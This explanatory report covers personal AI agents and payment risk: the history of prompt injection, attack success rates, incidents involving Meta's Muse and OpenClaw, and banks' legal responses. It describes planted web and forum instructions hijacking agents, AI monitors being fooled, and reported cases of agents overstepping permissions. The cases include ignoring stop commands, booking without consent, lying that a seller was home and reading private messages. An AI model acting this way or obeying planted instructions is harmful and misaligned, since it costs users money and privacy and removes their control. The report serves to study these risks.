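A user of a personal agent gives it general permission in advance, and the agent later chooses the payee and the amount. If someone deceives the agent, the payment may still count as authorized by the user. This makes transfer scams a closer legal precedent than stolen cards, where the thief never had permission.

Under Regulation E's commentary, if a consumer gives someone access to an account and that person spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer bears the whole loss until telling the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rule was written with relatives and co-workers in mind, but it could also apply to AI agents. If it did, a user who set a limit of $100 could not recover $900 that the agent sent by mistake.

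A user whose agent sent money because of a prompt injection would have a better argument. The attacker, who never had permission, arguably started the transfer by fraud, like a caller who tricks a customer into revealing a login code. The bank could answer that the agent used access the user had freely given. Regulation E does not settle the question. Banks have begun to write their own terms for agents, but a contract cannot waive a customer's rights under the Act.

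The British refund rule protects consumers who are tricked into paying. When an attacker hijacks an agent, the attacker deceives the software, and the consumer may not know until the money has gone. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests that, without guidance, regulators might extend the same approach to agents, with the two banks splitting the refund equally. The law firm warns that banks' total exposure could be large because agents can approve payments so quickly, and advises banks to consider sharing the risk with developers by contract.

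Extending the rule would still leave gaps. If an agent misreads an honest company's price, the result is a dispute about terms, which the British rule excludes. And because two banks would split the refunds, the agent's developer would have no direct reason to prevent attacks. Online platforms are in a similar position now, since they pay nothing towards the scams that begin on them.

### The four dates in each country

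| Event | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First public warning | 2016: Which? made its super-complaint | 2018: *The New York Times* reported that Zelle was vulnerable to fraud |
| Mass use | About 2010: Faster Payments carried hundreds of millions of payments a year | 2018: Zelle carried $119 billion |
| First widespread losses | 2017: banks recorded about 44,000 cases | 2021: four banks began recording the 193,000 Zelle scams they later disclosed |
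| First effective safeguard | 2024 (provisional): mandatory refunds, followed by a 36% fall in losses per pound sent | None for bank transfers as a whole |

The safeguard lag is about seven years in Britain, and in the United States it has reached five years and is still growing. British losses were probably widespread before anyone counted them, so the true lag there is probably longer. The British lag would be shorter if the voluntary code and name checks caused the fall in losses in 2022 and 2023, but losses had risen during the pandemic and might have fallen anyway. For Zelle alone, if the company's own figures are right, the first effective safeguard came in 2023, a lag of two years.

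## Muse, dots and earlier personal agents

Programmers described the main way to hijack a personal agent four years before Meta and OpenAI released their agents to the public. They spent those years looking for a complete fix and did not find one.

### Prompt injection gets a name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, showed how to override the instructions of a simple program built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. The program was supposed to translate whatever the user typed, but when Goodside typed an instruction to ignore the translation job and write something else, the model did so. The next day Simon Willison named the problem prompt injection, after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website.

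Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection because a database can receive commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, so developers can make prompt injection rarer but can't rule it out. Within a week Willison had published *You Can't Solve AI Security Problems with More AI*, which argued against relying on a second model to spot attacks. The second model would catch most of them, but attackers would keep trying until they found one it missed.

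Goodside's example was harmless because the attacker and the user were the same person. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed how a stranger could carry out the attack, and this is the form that threatens personal agents. The researchers put instructions on a web page, and the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing followed them when a user had the page open. The attacker needed no access to the user's account.

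By 2025 several companies offered browsers with an AI agent that could act on sites where the user was logged in. Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, tested Perplexity's Comet that summer. When asked to summarise a forum discussion, Comet followed instructions hidden in one of the comments, fetched a login code from the user's email and posted it where an attacker could read it. Perplexity changed Comet after Brave reported the flaw, but Brave said the first fixes were incomplete.

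Guardio, a security company, built a fake shop and asked Comet to buy a watch there. In some runs Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without checking with the user, while in others it stopped or asked. The shop was an ordinary purchase scam, with no instructions planted for the agent.

### How often planted instructions work

Tests of prompt injection differ in who attacks, how many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as success. In the spring of 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to break AI agents. Anthropic tested its own browser agent before a small trial that August and tested a newer model in November.

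| Date | Agent | Attacker | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to April 2025 | 22 agents from several developers | Contestants, who made 1.8 million attempts | About 3% |
| August 2025 | Claude in a browser, without added safeguards | 123 prepared test cases | 23.6% |
| August 2025 | Claude in a browser, with safeguards | The same kind of test | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, with newer safeguards | Software that adapts its attacks | About 1% |

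The competition's low rate does not mean those agents were safer than Claude. Many contestants were experimenting, and most attempts fail when thousands of people are guessing, whereas Anthropic picked test cases because they were likely to succeed.

A success rate per attempt also understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. Anthropic published results from a separate Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts, and 63% of the time with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of the 100 would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. The 63% figure suggests that the model consistently resisted some kinds of attack and was weak against others.

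Defences also perform much worse when attackers study them first. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks for each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

These measurements are about a year old, and the models in current agents are probably harder to fool. But even a 1% success rate could be profitable for an attacker. The Storm spammers made money from one order in 12 million messages. Suppose 50,000 agents read a page with a planted instruction in one week, and 1% of them, or 500, followed it. If the users' approval screens stopped nine in ten of those, 50 people would still be harmed, and the page would have cost the attacker almost nothing.

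### OpenClaw

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released a free, open-source personal agent in November 2025. It became very popular among programmers in late January 2026, around the time it took the name OpenClaw. It runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Depending on how the user sets it up, it can read files, control a browser, send email and run almost any command. OpenClaw's documentation warned that no way of setting it up was perfectly secure.

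Criminals were quick to exploit OpenClaw's skills, add-ons that extend the agent and that anyone could upload to a public library. In early February the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious. Most of these included instructions to install an extra program, which then stole passwords and cryptocurrency. This old trick relied on fooling the user more than the AI model. Koi's count doesn't show how many people installed a malicious skill or what they lost.

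OpenClaw could also do damage without an attacker. Later that month Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked it to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But the agent began deleting emails from Yue's real inbox, and continued despite messages from Yue's phone telling it to stop, until Yue ran to the computer and shut it down.

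Yue said the real inbox contained more text than the model could process at once, so the software replaced the earlier conversation with a summary that left out the instruction to wait. A rule stated only in the conversation can be lost this way. Building the rule into the software around the model prevents this, because the software blocks the action even if the summary omits the rule.

Both companies that later launched mass-market agents knew about OpenClaw. Yue worked in the division that built Muse, and Steinberger joined OpenAI in February to work on personal agents.

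### What Muse can reach and how Meta limits it

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for American adults. Users can talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and Ortutay reports that it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate on their behalf. It keeps working after they close the app. Meta's launch artwork shows it connecting to services including Slack, Dropbox, Shopify and the accounting program QuickBooks.

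Muse spread much faster than earlier agents. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which retells a Guardian report, puts Muse at 3 million downloads by late September. The article dates the American release to 22 September, perhaps because Meta only took sign-ups at first. Muse had passed 10 million downloads by mid-November, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). Meta released it in Britain on 24 November.

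Three of Muse's protections matter most for the incidents that followed.

Muse runs in Meta's data centres on its own virtual machine (VM), which Meta calls Muse Secure VM. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that software keeps separate from others on the same hardware. If Muse opens a malicious file there, the file should not be able to reach the user's phone or another user's data. But the separation doesn't stop Muse from misusing an account it has logged in to. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* that Muse launched without its strongest privacy protection, a "Confidential VM" planned for later in the year. Confidential computing generally keeps data encrypted while a machine processes it, so that even the company running the machine can't read it.

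According to Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, a second agent called Sentinel helps check that Muse does nothing online that the user hasn't approved. Willison criticised this kind of approach, using AI to police AI, in 2022. It can still be worthwhile as one layer among several, since an attacker then has to fool both agents.

The user also sets permissions, which can apply once or permanently. Sentinel enforces these permissions, so if a user grants one without understanding how much it covers, Sentinel will allow actions the user never wanted.

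Meta had some evidence before the launch that these protections would be needed. Chen reports that in internal tests Muse uploaded data without authorisation and opened a child's private iCloud photos. Meta's engineers could fix the causes they found, but the tests also showed that Muse sometimes went further into people's data than they wanted, and it did so again after the launch.

Amazon blocked Muse from its shop in September, saying that the agent did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Gruber (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocks Meta’s Muse AI Assistant* that Amazon would not stop a human assistant from shopping for someone, but that Meta probably blocks unauthorised software from Facebook and Instagram. Amazon has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out, so its complaint is not neutral evidence about Muse's security. Some banks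 have also refused access to agents.

### What OpenAI's dots can reach

OpenAI announced dots on 29 September, three weeks after Muse. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes them as "always on" helpers that users can reach through ChatGPT and workplace services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Like Muse, dots run on their own cloud computers.

ChatGPT may already have a lot of information about a user from years of conversations. Users can turn off memory sharing between ChatGPT and dots. This doesn't automatically delete what an agent has already received, but they can ask OpenAI to delete it. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in its whole transaction history within seconds. A user who changes their mind a minute later can stop further access but can't undo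 the access the agent has already had.

OpenAI at first limited dots to Pro subscribers, so Muse has had many more chances to go wrong in public. A longer list of known incidents for Muse would therefore not show that it is less safe than dots.

### A stranger comes to collect a keyboard

Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September and let Muse deal with buyers. Robb entered a pickup address and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so Muse could reply without asking each time.

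On a Saturday a buyer called Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available. Muse replied at once, agreed a price and sent the address. Several hours later Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and messaged from outside the building. Muse answered "yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit. The family waited about 20 minutes and left. An hour later Muse apologised in Robb's name for having "got tied up".

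The Guardian reviewed the messages and spoke to both men, so there is little doubt about what Muse sent. The dispute is over whether Robb had allowed it. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, first replied that Meta had investigated similar reports and always found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, noted at the time that it was impossible to tell from the screenshots whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

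After an investigation, Singleton said that Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls". EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports Robb's explanation that the permanent permission covered a standard reply containing the address. Robb had thought Muse could answer questions but would ask again before accepting an offer or inviting someone over.

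Muse later wrote to Robb, "I never asked for consent." This is weak evidence, because a language model's account of its own behaviour is newly written text and may not match the record of what it did. Meta's records are better evidence about permissions, but they don't explain why Muse told a waiting family that Robb was at home. That message was false whatever the permission settings, and no seller would have approved it.

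The harm was small. Usman's family wasted an evening, and a stranger learned where Robb lived. It could have been much worse if the buyer had been a thief, who would then have known that nobody had come to the door. Robb says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer, which would help users who read it. Requiring a separate approval before giving out a home address would also protect those who don't.

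### Shared chats that anyone could find

Muse users could share a conversation by creating a web link. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Claroc found they could open pages from more than 6,800 of these links.

Each link contained the chat's title and a string of random characters, which should have made it impossible to guess. But when someone opened a link, it ended up in a searchable database of visited web addresses, of the kind security researchers use to trace malicious websites. Claroc's researchers could therefore find the links by searching the database, and they wrote that "it took one query".

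The pages included loan applications, details of bank transactions and income, and company revenue documents. The users had chosen to share these, but presumably only with particular people. Meta said it had turned the sharing feature off.

This was an ordinary web security mistake, not a fault in the AI model. A separate computer for each user and a second agent checking Muse's actions could not have prevented it. It was serious because people give agents detailed personal information. A leaked search history might suggest that someone needs a loan, while a leaked conversation with an agent filling in the loan application would contain their income and address.

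Claroc's work shows that strangers could read the pages. It does not show whether any criminals did so before Meta turned the feature off.

### Muse reads messages on Signal

On 18 November Reuters reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described problems with Muse. One employee said Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. "I definitely did not grant it access to other apps," she wrote.

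Signal encrypts a message so that nobody can read it on the way to the recipient's phone. The phone has to decrypt the message to display it, and a notification can contain the readable text. An app with permission to read notifications can see that text without breaking the encryption. SSL likewise protected card numbers only on their way to shops.

Reuters repeated the test with staff from Signal and researchers from the AI Now Institute. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse read Signal messages through notifications on an Android phone. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools, which help disabled people use a computer. The same requests failed on an iPhone. The Signal report is much better supported than most of the others because outsiders reproduced the result.

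The dispute is again about consent. A colleague of the employee found that Muse had permission to read Android notifications by default. According to Ma's *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (2026), a Meta spokesperson said that Android users have to opt in and Mac users have to confirm access twice. Meta also said that employees use different versions of Muse from the public, which might explain the contradiction. Or users may agree to notification access during setup without realising that it includes private messages from every other app on the phone. The tests support this to some extent. InternetUA's *Проблеми з конфіденційністю. ШІ-агент Meta Muse може розкривати приватні дані користувачів* (2026) reports that Muse could use permissions from the initial setup more broadly than users expected.

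Muse's separate cloud computer gave no protection in this case, because the messages came from the user's own phone and Mac. The sister had even less control, since she had not installed Muse or agreed to anything. She had also chosen an encrypted service for her message.

Apple has announced changes to macOS that restrict other companies' use of the accessibility tools and create separate permissions for AI agents. Google and Meta said they were also working to give users more control. Apple's changes should protect people from every agent on a Mac, including those from companies that care less about privacy than Meta does.

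### Bank balances that may not exist

Another employee had been chatting with Muse about the weather and tides for fishing when it mentioned two bank balances, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never connected a bank account or discussed banking with Muse, and he feared it was sending him someone else's information. Colleagues received messages about childcare they had not requested, products they had not ordered and a coffee table they were not buying. One called this a "possible cross-account context leak".

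Muse may have either mixed up its users' data, which would be a serious failure of the separation Meta promised, or invented the messages. In early November a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to start conversations between sessions, and that it seemed to be making things up in response. What it made up tended to be about "the most uncomfortable topics, like finances/security/safety".

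Ma writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", meaning that the model made them up. Constantin reports that Reuters could not establish whether they were real. Meta called them isolated incidents and said that many were hallucinations it had fixed, but it did not say that all of them were.

The model seems more likely to have invented these details than to have leaked another user's data. A model that has to say something to a user who has said nothing will easily produce a plausible reminder, and precise figures are weak evidence of a leak because it can invent those too. The range of topics is also consistent with invention. Meta could settle the question by checking its logs for any other user's data in those sessions, or by checking whether any user had those balances on that day. Until someone outside Meta sees the result of such a check, a leak remains possible.

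Even invented balances can do harm. Someone who trusts the figure might make a payment their real account can't cover. After enough false alarms, users might ignore a true one.

### Money spent or nearly spent

One Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Of the reported incidents, this is the closest to a financial loss caused by an agent. The claim is based on an internal post, and it is unclear what the booking cost, whether Airbnb or Meta refunded it, and which version of Muse the employee was using. The public version is supposed to ask before each purchase, so either that check failed or the employee's version worked differently.

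Employees also complained that Muse had invented prices and given them false information about purchases. Losses from such mistakes would not appear in fraud figures. A columnist also nearly lost $414, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*.

None of these reports documents a member of the public who lost money because of Muse and failed to get it back. That is mildly encouraging after 10 million downloads, but the number of downloads does not measure how many people let Muse pay for things. Complaints about payments also take time to appear, as PayPal's founders learned, and Muse had been available for less than three months at the start of December.

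### Regulators ask questions

On 23 November Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced a multi-state investigation into Muse. It covers the reports of stray bank balances and reports that Muse builds profiles of its users. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) explains that Knudsen has sent Meta a civil investigative demand, which attorneys general use to formally request documents before deciding whether to sue. The demand covers how Meta uses Muse users' data, how well its age checks work, and whether Muse creates a profile "for every person in the user's life".

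Meta has 30 days, until late December, to respond. Knudsen has not named the other states. The demand could produce the logs that would show whether the bank balances were real, though the public might not see them unless the case goes to court.

Britain's data protection regulator published advice for users on the day Muse launched there, according to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026). This is a weak form of anticipatory learning because it relies on each user to find and follow the advice.

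### Errors, oversteps and near misses

| Event | Kind of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard sale | Overstepping, plus an error when Muse said Robb was at home | Near miss |
| Shared chats | Ordinary software flaw | Private records open to strangers |
| Signal messages | Overstepping | Loss of privacy, no reported loss of money |
| Bank balances | Error if Muse invented them, software flaw if they were real | Near miss if invented, data breach if real |
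| Airbnb booking | Overstepping | Financial loss unless someone refunded it |

Whether an agent overstepped depends on what the user would have said if asked beforehand. Neither Robb, in the keyboard sale, nor the user whose Signal messages were involved thought they had agreed to what Muse did. Meta would dispute that Muse overstepped, because in its view both users had given permission. Their cases suggest that the most common problem so far is that users think they are giving one permission and the software records a different one.

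None of the five incidents was an outside attack on the agent, although researchers had warned of such attacks for four years. Meta's defences may be working. Criminals may not have started attacking agents yet, since JPMorgan Chase and others keep agents away from the accounts most worth robbing. Or some attacks may have succeeded unnoticed. The incidents don't show which of these explanations are correct.

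Meta and Apple responded to most of the problems within weeks, before any large loss, which counts as anticipation. But the public learned of these near misses largely by luck. Robb reviews technology for a living and has a large audience; an ordinary seller who had the same experience might have apologised to the buyer and told nobody. Claroc chose to publish its findings, and Reuters obtained posts that Meta had meant to keep internal.

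For personal agents, only two of the four dates used to compare technologies are known so far.

| Event | Year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First public warning | 2022 | Goodside demonstrated prompt injection and Willison named it |
| Mass use | 2026 | Muse passed 10 million downloads |
| First widespread losses | Not established | The known incidents involve few people and little money |
| First effective safeguard | Not established | Nobody publishes a regular count of losses that a safeguard could reduce |

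The warning could also date from 2023, when Greshake and colleagues showed that a stranger's web page could steer a user's chatbot. Either way, developers had at least three years to prepare before agents reached millions of people.

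## How banks and card networks responded to agents in 2026

Within three months of Muse's launch, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab had said outside agents could not move their customers' money. Several banks had also written terms that make customers pay for an agent's mistakes. Meanwhile, Google, Visa and Mastercard were developing ways for an agent to prove what its user had allowed.

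Only some of these responses prevent losses. If a bank stops a hijacked agent from sending $5,000, the customer keeps the money. A contract that makes the customer liable for such payments doesn't prevent the loss, and it gives the bank less reason to stop the next payment.

### What banks expected to go wrong

In autumn 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association held a symposium on payments by agents, with banks, card networks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. Its January 2026 paper gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent for five apples and gets five pounds of them. The shopper complains to the shop and the agent's developer, and then to the bank. Banks at the symposium expected to receive most such complaints, because technology companies have offered little customer service. One fault in a popular agent could also produce thousands of similar disputes at once.

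Agents also make fraud harder to detect. Banks look for payments from unusual places, so they can mistake a customer's agent running in a distant data centre for a thief. A malicious agent could learn which payments a bank blocks, then spread payments it allows across several accounts and shops to avoid attention.

The association also worried that agents would choose payment methods with weaker protection. An agent might pay in cryptocurrency because its developer earns more that way or because the method is cheaper, and the user would learn that they had no refund rights only after something went wrong.

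Examiners visit banks regularly to look for problems before customers lose money, while AI developers mostly face enforcement afterwards. The association represents banks, so it has an interest in pointing out this difference. It thought federal action unlikely under the Trump administration, and instead of asking for new laws straight away, it suggested private rules, like those of the card networks, that would bind developers and merchants as well as banks.

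On 24 September 2026, just over two weeks after Muse's launch, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reported a warning from a group of global banks. The banks said shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, and that the technology risked outpacing consumer protections.

### Four companies keep agents away from customers' money

The bans came within one week in October. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes the reasons three of the banks gave. JPMorgan told investors that "rogue agents" could number in the thousands, and said it would block outside agents until it had finished its own tools to protect customers. Bank of America said it would restrict agents while it worked out who is liable for payments they authorise. It also wants a person to approve any money leaving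 an account. Citi said it does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can still give some data services read-only access.

Schwab, a brokerage and bank, was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

The banks also had a commercial reason. Many customers leave spare money in current accounts that pay almost nothing, and an agent could move it every night to an account that pays more. Someone with $10,000 would earn $10 a year at the average American rate of 0.1%, and $330 at 3.3%, the low end of the rates Apollo's chief economist thought agents could find. Albu reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

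JPMorgan is building its own service, Smart Cash, to move customers' idle money, so it does not object to automatic transfers in principle. A bank's own software is safer for it to allow because the bank can test the software and see everything it does. The bank can also decide which accounts the money may go to.

The safety reason still looks genuine. Anthropic has no deposits to protect, yet it bars its own agent, Duet, from moving money between bank accounts. Concern for safety and a desire to keep deposits would lead to different rules on transfers between a customer's own accounts at different banks. These transfers carry less risk of theft than payments to strangers but pose most of the threat to deposits. A bank that let agents pay strangers but blocked these transfers would struggle to justify the block on safety grounds.

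The bans do more to prevent loss than anything else banks did in 2026, and banks adopted them before anyone had recorded widespread losses. But a ban only works if the bank can recognise an agent, and an agent that logs in with the customer's password can look much like the customer. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, citing Axios, reported in late October that major banks were finding agents inside customers' accounts, often because customers had handed over their passwords. Schwab's count of blocked attempts does not show how many others succeeded.

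Customers who want an agent to manage their money may move it to a payment app or cryptocurrency service that accepts agents but offers fewer refunds. The bans also don't stop agents from paying shops by card.

### What Citi's new terms cover

In November 2026, Citi added a section on outside AI agents to its online user agreement (Citi, 2026). In it, Citi warns customers not to use these agents and sets out what happens if they do.

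- **The agent's actions.** Citi treats everything the agent does in the account as authorised by the customer. The customer is responsible if the agent misunderstands an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law".
- **Leaked passwords.** If login details that the customer gave to an agent are then "shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi treats whatever anyone does with them as authorised too.
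- **Investigation.** Citi says it has no duty to investigate whether an action was valid, even if it contradicts what the customer told the agent. Monitoring the agent is the customer's job.
- **Personal data.** By letting an agent in, the customer authorises Citi to disclose sensitive information to it, and Citi's privacy notice does not cover what happens next.

These terms cover both main ways of hacking an agent. The sentence about leaks applies when a criminal steals the password from the agent. The sentence about mistakes and exceeded authority applies when a criminal uses prompt injection to make the agent send money, because the agent itself took the action. Only the sentence about mistakes and exceeded authority has an exception for applicable law.

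The section covers only access through Citi's website and app, and it does not apply to agents that Citi provides. It probably does not cover an agent that pays a shop with a Citi card number without logging in to the bank.

Other banks made similar changes. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean news article, reports that PNC changed its terms on 18 November and that Citizens emailed its customers the same week. Both said they would not be responsible for what an outside agent does once a customer has given it access. Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November, count an AI agent as one of the customer's representatives and treat its transactions as authorised, including ones the customer did not want. Wells Fargo calls this a clarification (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026), and a Citi spokesperson described Citi's change similarly.

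### Whether a contract can override Regulation E

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers. Under Regulation E's commentary, an agreement also cannot give a consumer more liability for an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in guidance that a bank could not rely on an agreement that removes a customer's protection because the customer shared account information with a third party.

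A ban on waivers protects only the rights a customer already has, and payments by agents are not clearly unauthorised. If a payment is authorised under Regulation E, the customer has no right to a refund, so the bank's contract does not waive one.

The terms are therefore strongest when an agent exceeds its instructions, because Regulation E's rule on relatives and co-workers who overspend may already make the customer bear that loss. The rule refers to a "person", which the regulation defines to include companies, so a bank could argue that a Muse user gave the password to Meta. That argument is weaker for an agent such as OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer, because the user may not have given the password to anyone else.

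Citi's claim about leaked passwords is much weaker. If a thief steals a password that a customer gave to an agent, the thief's payments are probably unauthorised, however careless the customer was, because the customer didn't give the thief the password. Regulation E would then limit the loss to $50 for a consumer who reports the theft quickly. Citi's agreement also applies to some small businesses, which Regulation E doesn't protect, so the clause may well be enforceable against them.

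An older section of the same agreement says that Citi will consider any access with the customer's login details "duly authorized", whoever is using them. Read literally, that would make the customer liable for any losses from a stolen password. Regulation E's limits on the customer's liability apply anyway, and they should also apply despite the new sentence.

송 reports that no court or regulator appears to have tested how these rules apply to AI agents. In January, Lande (2026) warned in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe, while the Consumer Bankers Association said that month that consumers might have to pay for their agents' mistakes. The Act requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised. The new terms look like an attempt to meet that requirement in advance by having customers agree that all their agents' transfers are authorised.

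Even an unenforceable clause can save a bank money, because few people will sue over a few hundred dollars and some who read the new terms will not even ask for a refund. A customer who does sue and wins can recover the loss, legal costs and up to $1,000 more.

The terms might prevent some losses by discouraging customers from sharing their passwords. They might also make banks slower to notice new attacks. Citi claims that it need not investigate, and if its staff applied that claim to customers' complaints, the bank could miss patterns of fraud, as British banks once did with cash machines. Regulation E still requires a bank to investigate a reported error, normally within ten business days.

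### How an agent can prove what its user allowed

Whoever pays for an agent's mistakes, a bank can see that the agent spent $400 but not what the shopper asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, tries to solve this problem with records that the shopper and the shop sign digitally.

Suppose a shopper wants a refurbished laptop with 16 GB of memory for no more than $450. Google's original design works roughly like this when the shopper does not plan to be present for the purchase:

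1. The agent turns the request into a record that includes the price limit and an expiry date. The shopper checks the record and signs it with a secret key on her phone, perhaps by using a fingerprint.
2. The agent finds a laptop for $400. The shop signs an offer that states the exact model, price and delivery terms, so it can't change them later.
3. The shop compares its offer with the shopper's signed request. If it is not sure that the two match, it can ask for her to come back and confirm.
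4. The card issuer receives a separate record showing that an agent is making the payment and whether the shopper was present. It can use this to decide whether to approve the payment.
5. If there is a dispute, the signed records show what the shopper requested and what the shop offered.

If the shopper is present, she signs the exact basket instead, which leaves less room to dispute what she approved. Changing a signed record invalidates the signature, so a hijacked agent can't raise the spending limit from $450 to $4,500 without being detected.

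Visa and Mastercard launched schemes for agents in 2025, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Both replace the card number with a token, a substitute number linked to a particular agent. The card issuer can restrict the token to a certain amount, shop or period. A thief cannot use the token freely elsewhere, and the issuer can cancel it without replacing the card.

These schemes also identify the agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key to tell registered shopping agents from other automated visitors. This would address Amazon's complaint that Muse did not identify itself, but Amazon would still have commercial reasons to keep it out.

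A Know-Your-Agent framework followed in September 2026. It is named after the "know your customer" checks that banks make before opening an account, and is meant to establish who is responsible for an agent and whom it acts for before it can pay. This could keep out fake agents that criminals build to collect card details, a threat the Consumer Bankers Association's paper also warned about. But a well-known developer's agent can pass every identity check and still follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page.

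Spending limits and restricted tokens prevent losses, or at least cap them. This conclusion is based on how they work, because agents have not been making payments long enough to show whether fraud falls. Like SET, the 1997 protocol for online card payments, they also need shops, banks and developers to adopt compatible systems. Adoption is easier now because most phones can already store a secret key and check a fingerprint.

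These checks don't show whether the agent made a good choice. If the shopper asks for "a good laptop for editing video" and the agent buys a slow one for $400, the price is within her $450 limit, the shop is real and every signature is valid. The record proves what she asked for, but people can still disagree about what "good" means. A purchase would also pass these checks if a planted instruction had steered the agent to an overpriced laptop within the limit.

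Signed records may weaken a shopper's case in a dispute, as critics of the SET payment protocol feared. If she taps to approve a basket without reading it, the issuer can show that she signed for the exact items in it.

### Who pays for the wrong $400 laptop

American law has long allowed software to make binding purchases. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. Its drafters compared such software to a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the rules.

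UETA lets a person cancel some purchases made by mistake while dealing with a shop's software, for example when someone types 10 instead of 1 on the shop's website and gets no chance to correct it. It has no similar protection for errors made by the shopper's own agent.

The shopper, then, probably has to pay in the simplest case, where the shop accurately describes a laptop with 8 GB of memory, the agent misreads the listing and buys it for $400, and the shop delivers that laptop. The table compares this with three other ways the purchase could go wrong. The last column assumes that the agent logs in to Citi and pays from the shopper's bank account.

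| What went wrong | Credit card | Debit card | Payment through Citi's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread an accurate listing | Shopper pays $400 | Shopper pays $400 | Shopper pays $400 |
| The agent spent $400 despite a $300 limit | Unclear: $50 at most if the law counts it as unauthorised, otherwise $400 | Probably $400 | $400 under Citi's terms, and Regulation E probably agrees |
| A thief stole the payment details from the agent and spent $400 | $50 at most by law, and usually nothing under card-network rules | Usually nothing under card-network rules; $50 by law if she reports it quickly | $400 under Citi's terms, but probably $50 under Regulation E if she reports it quickly |
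| The shop sent a different laptop from the one it described | Nothing, if she wins the dispute | Nothing, if she wins under card-network rules | $400, unless the shop refunds her |

The second row is unclear for credit cards because liability depends on whether the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A shopper who saved her card in the agent gave it some authority, and the issuer could not have known about a limit she mentioned only in conversation. If she had set the $300 limit on a token instead, the issuer would have refused the payment. She would also weaken her case by keeping the laptop, because a purchase that benefits the cardholder does not count as unauthorised.

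Credit and debit card protections differ most when the shop is at fault. Federal law lets credit card customers dispute charges for goods that did not arrive as agreed. Regulation E has no such rule for debit cards, so debit card customers depend on chargeback rights that the networks offer voluntarily. Customers who pay directly from a bank account may have neither protection.

The easiest way to fix the problem in the first row is often to return the laptop. British law gives online shoppers 14 days to cancel most purchases for any reason, so an agent's mistake may cost them little more than return postage. American shoppers depend on the shop's policy, and refurbished goods sometimes can't be returned.

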